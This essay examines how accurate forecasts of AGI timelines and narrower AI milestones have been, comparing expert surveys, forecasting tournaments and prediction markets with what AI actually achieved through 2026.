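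Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer to the objection that uncertain forecasts could be wrong in either direction. They think anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom must justify the numbers behind the request. On this view, weak forecasts count against burdensome restrictions, whichever direction the forecasts err in. But this argument is about what must be proved before a government acts, so it doesn't help predict whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2060.

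### What a five-year rule would throw out

These are some of the main forecasts, with what each group of forecasters had to predict:

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Early date | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
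| Metaculus users, February 2026 | An AI meets four conditions, which include robotic skills | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that an AI on sale beats top professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |

The first two rows come from Grace and colleagues, the third from 80,000 Hours, and the last from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's full definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Superforecasters who answered the same question gave a median of 2047.

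The panel's dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so they are earlier than they would be without that condition. The median expert gave the condition an 80% chance of being met. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

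Someone who ignores every forecast beyond five years would have to discard the 50% date in every row. The survey medians are the furthest past that limit, since from late 2026, 2047 is about 20 years away and 2116 about 90. People who doubt that AGI is near often quote these dates, but they can't consistently do so while dismissing all forecasts beyond five years. The rule would still allow much of the case for early AGI. Metaculus users give at least a 25% chance of AGI within five years, and according to 80,000 Hours, the heads of AI companies have been predicting it in two to five years. There are good reasons to be wary of company heads' forecasts, such as their need to raise money, even though those forecasts fall within the limit.

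Sceptics can still fairly use the short-range part of a long forecast. A group that expects AGI around 2050 is also predicting that it probably won't come by 2031, which is a short-range forecast. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, but only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Someone could cite the second figure without relying on a forecast 38 years out. But that means trusting forecasters about AGI, which the five-year claim is supposed to rule out.

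People who expect AGI soon also use the horizon argument. In the discussion under *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter discounts these superforecasters because they earned their reputation on near-term political events and might do worse on a new technology over the long term. That's a fair point, but it also applies to Metaculus, whose users built their record mostly on short-range questions.

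### The discount that survives

The best evidence against precise AGI dates comes from the surveys. The two questions in the 2023 survey seem to describe almost the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. People who got the occupations question had first considered several jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their workers. Sarma and colleagues make that mistake when they say the 2116 date requires economic deployment, since the survey's instructions were to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

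Even for a single definition, respondents gave very different dates depending on how the question was worded. For the tasks question, the survey gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Logically, the two versions should get the same answer. Many respondents had probably never worked out a date before and came up with one on the spot.

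Sarma and colleagues rate specific AGI dates as a weak signal and advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on them. That is about as large a discount as the evidence supports. It applies equally to someone nearly certain that AGI will arrive in 2028 and someone nearly certain that it won't arrive before 2060.

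## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The surveys' AGI dates can't be scored yet, but the same researchers also forecast smaller advances, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. When forecasts have been wrong since about 2022, AI has usually advanced sooner than forecasters expected. Forecasts about robots and self-driving cars have tended to be too early, as were many famous predictions from the field's first decades.

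### The early predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They couldn't distinguish the experts' dates from the non-experts', which suggests that expertise made little difference to the predictions. Over a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Many of the dates were still in the future, so the study mostly compared the predictions with each other and couldn't show how accurate the experts would turn out to be.

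Such collections are also a poor sample of the field. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in a similar collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Some of AI's founders were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be improving themselves explosively by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved this to about 1994. But Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the hype of this period. The best-known example is a 1970 article in *Life*, which quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The article was careless, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald",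 and Minsky denied having made the prediction.

After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might come in the next couple of decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022 without such a machine, so the largest group was right. Predicting that something will take more than 50 years is easier than predicting a particular date, and nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Still, the famous quotations give a misleading picture of what the field expected.

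### The 2016 survey, ten years on

Grace and colleagues ran their first survey in May and June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts reached their deadline in mid-2026. Besides AGI, they asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The researchers they surveyed expected 20 of the 32 to become feasible within ten years.

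The early results looked good. Alexander graded the milestones in 2023 and found that the researchers had forecast six too early and six too late, usually by a small margin. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

Levermore (2023) scored the same milestones for Rethink Priorities. He judged that AI had reached ten of them by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine the researchers had expected. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Shuffling the forecasts randomly among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come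 first.

These scores depend on personal judgement. Levermore changed two of his verdicts after publication, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander counted the high-school history essay as done, while Levermore at first did not. The evidence was also limited to forecasts of about six years or less, and the longer ones have done much worse. This table compares some of the dates that Alexander gives for both surveys with what happened:

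| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
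| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026, with one doubt |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American university students. Its problems are very hard but have known solutions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school pupils, in July 2025. By October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems. It also appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000 with a million-dollar prize for each, though formal validation could take several years. An AI that can solve this many open problems can match the best students on problems with known answers, so the 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late.

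The doubt about publishable theorems arises because the milestone requires AI to come up with such theorems as well as prove them routinely. People posed the open problems that AI solved, so a strict judge might wait a little longer before counting the milestone as reached. Even so, 2066 looks about 40 years too late. Grace and colleagues combined both versions of the question, which only brings the forecast forward to about 2060.

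The forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds, by contrast, were too early, since both were overdue when Alexander checked in 2023. Angry Birds is weak evidence of a mistake, because the survey asked only what a lab could do, and Levermore thinks AI missed the milestone mostly because no lab seriously tried. Laundry is a better example. The researchers thought a robot would need between five and six years to learn to fold clothes, and AI would need half a century to learn to do original mathematics.

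### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

The "none later" is weak evidence because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest date in the new forecasts was 2024, so no forecast had yet had time to prove too early. The same problem affects any check of long forecasts before they come due. A forecast of 2066 can be shown to be too late in 2026 if the event happens then, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2066.

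Some of the events had already happened, which is better evidence of a mistake. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the researchers predicted that milestone for 2027. Respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, since it's odd for a survey to ask when something will happen if it already has. That doesn't explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which the researchers expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met all five, according to the judges Alexander cites.

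The forecasters also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI did the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2, and they again expected Angry Birds to come first.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a date. A task that seems moderately hard gets "about six years" whether someone asks in 2016 or 2022. If everyone answered this way, every date would have moved later by six years between the surveys, and if nobody did, the dates would have moved only in response to news about AI. The median date moved later by three years. The explanation also fits the good results from 2016, which now look partly lucky, since people who answer this way will sometimes be right by chance. But it can't explain everything, because the forecasts for the Putnam and for publishable theorems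 moved earlier by more than 20 years.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives a fairer test of bias. Many of its questions asked about results by a fixed date, so forecasters could err in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

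| What AI was tested on | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the squared error is about .95 for the superforecasters and .84 for the experts, compared with .25 for a forecast of 50%. The forecasts were made about three years ahead, well within the range where Tetlock's experts had kept most of their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

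The two groups were still about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, because most of those questions weren't about AI. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters' mistakes about AI didn't come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

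The comparison with simple rules had much the same result as in EPJ. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including human extinction, were all close to zero. The results therefore give no grounds for dismissing the more worried forecasters as less accurate, or for favoring them as more accurate. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest link. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

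Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AGI by 2030. People who expected AGI early predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Forecasts from the last two years

Half the questions in that survey were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The median forecast was close on most of them. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecasters expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the best model got 40.7%. They were slightly too high on one programming test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and much too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited participants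 mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they were probably far more bullish than the public.

Groups that expected slower AI progress made less accurate forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

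In spring 2026, a panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. Todd reports that a model had already reached 3 hours in April, the month the survey opened.

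The largest misses were in mathematics. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers gave a date of about 2054. AI seems to have done it in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of this happening by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

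Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he gives the numbers, including one that may prove too high. He expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in July.

### Why were so many forecasts too slow?

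Distance in time can't be the main reason for the errors, because many of them were about the near future. Forecasters thought some milestones were years away that AI reached within three months, and they missed by wide margins on questions that resolved in one to three years. The largest group in the 1972 survey, by contrast, was right about the next 50 years. These results show that a forecast about AI isn't reliable just because it falls within five years. They don't show that forecasts stay accurate over longer periods, since hardly any long-range forecasts about AI can be checked yet.

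Todd offers a better explanation for his own errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so an AI that still fails almost every question may be only a few doublings from answering most of them correctly. Someone who expects the score to rise by the same number of points each year will greatly underestimate progress in the middle of the range.

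Both are mistakes about a trend, and forecasters can correct them. Todd says his forecasts improved after he did so at the end of 2025. When past forecasts have been too late, that is a reason to check whether a forecaster has accounted for the recent trend, but it doesn't justify making every date earlier by a fixed amount. If someone in 1975 had decided to make every forecast later because Simon and Good had been too early, that adjustment would have made the survey forecasts of the last few years even worse.

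### The forecasts that came too early

Predictions with early dates have kept failing too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 more failures, made between 1950 and 2025. Because the first site collects the most publicized predictions and the second only failures, neither can show how often predictions with early dates fail. But they do show that well-informed people can be badly overconfident about the next few years.

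Self-driving cars are the clearest case. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Respondents to the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues were more cautious. Their median forecast for AI that can drive a truck was 2027, which has not yet arrived.

Compared with thinking, physical work has generally been harder for AI than forecasters assumed. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house and 22 before it could prove publishable theorems, but the theorems took only about three. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive if the definition includes robotics than if it is limited to non-physical work.

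Even the most careful forecasts of very fast progress have been somewhat too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and then far surpassing people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd gives a similar range of 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the pace, the takeoff they had described would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for a slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff. This error is much smaller than the 28 years by which researchers seem to have been wrong about the Millennium Prize problem.

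### From benchmarks to AGI

Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI progress were about tests and mathematics problems, and AGI requires much more. Epoch AI points out that even a benchmark designed to measure AI research uses clean tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. An AI could score very well on the benchmark and still be unable to take over real research.

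Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and be decades apart on AGI, partly because one thinks the scores track progress towards AGI and the other thinks they mostly measure skill at tests. A surprisingly high score should move the first person's AGI date much more than the second's.

Results outside the tests are mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, which suggests that customers find the models useful. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
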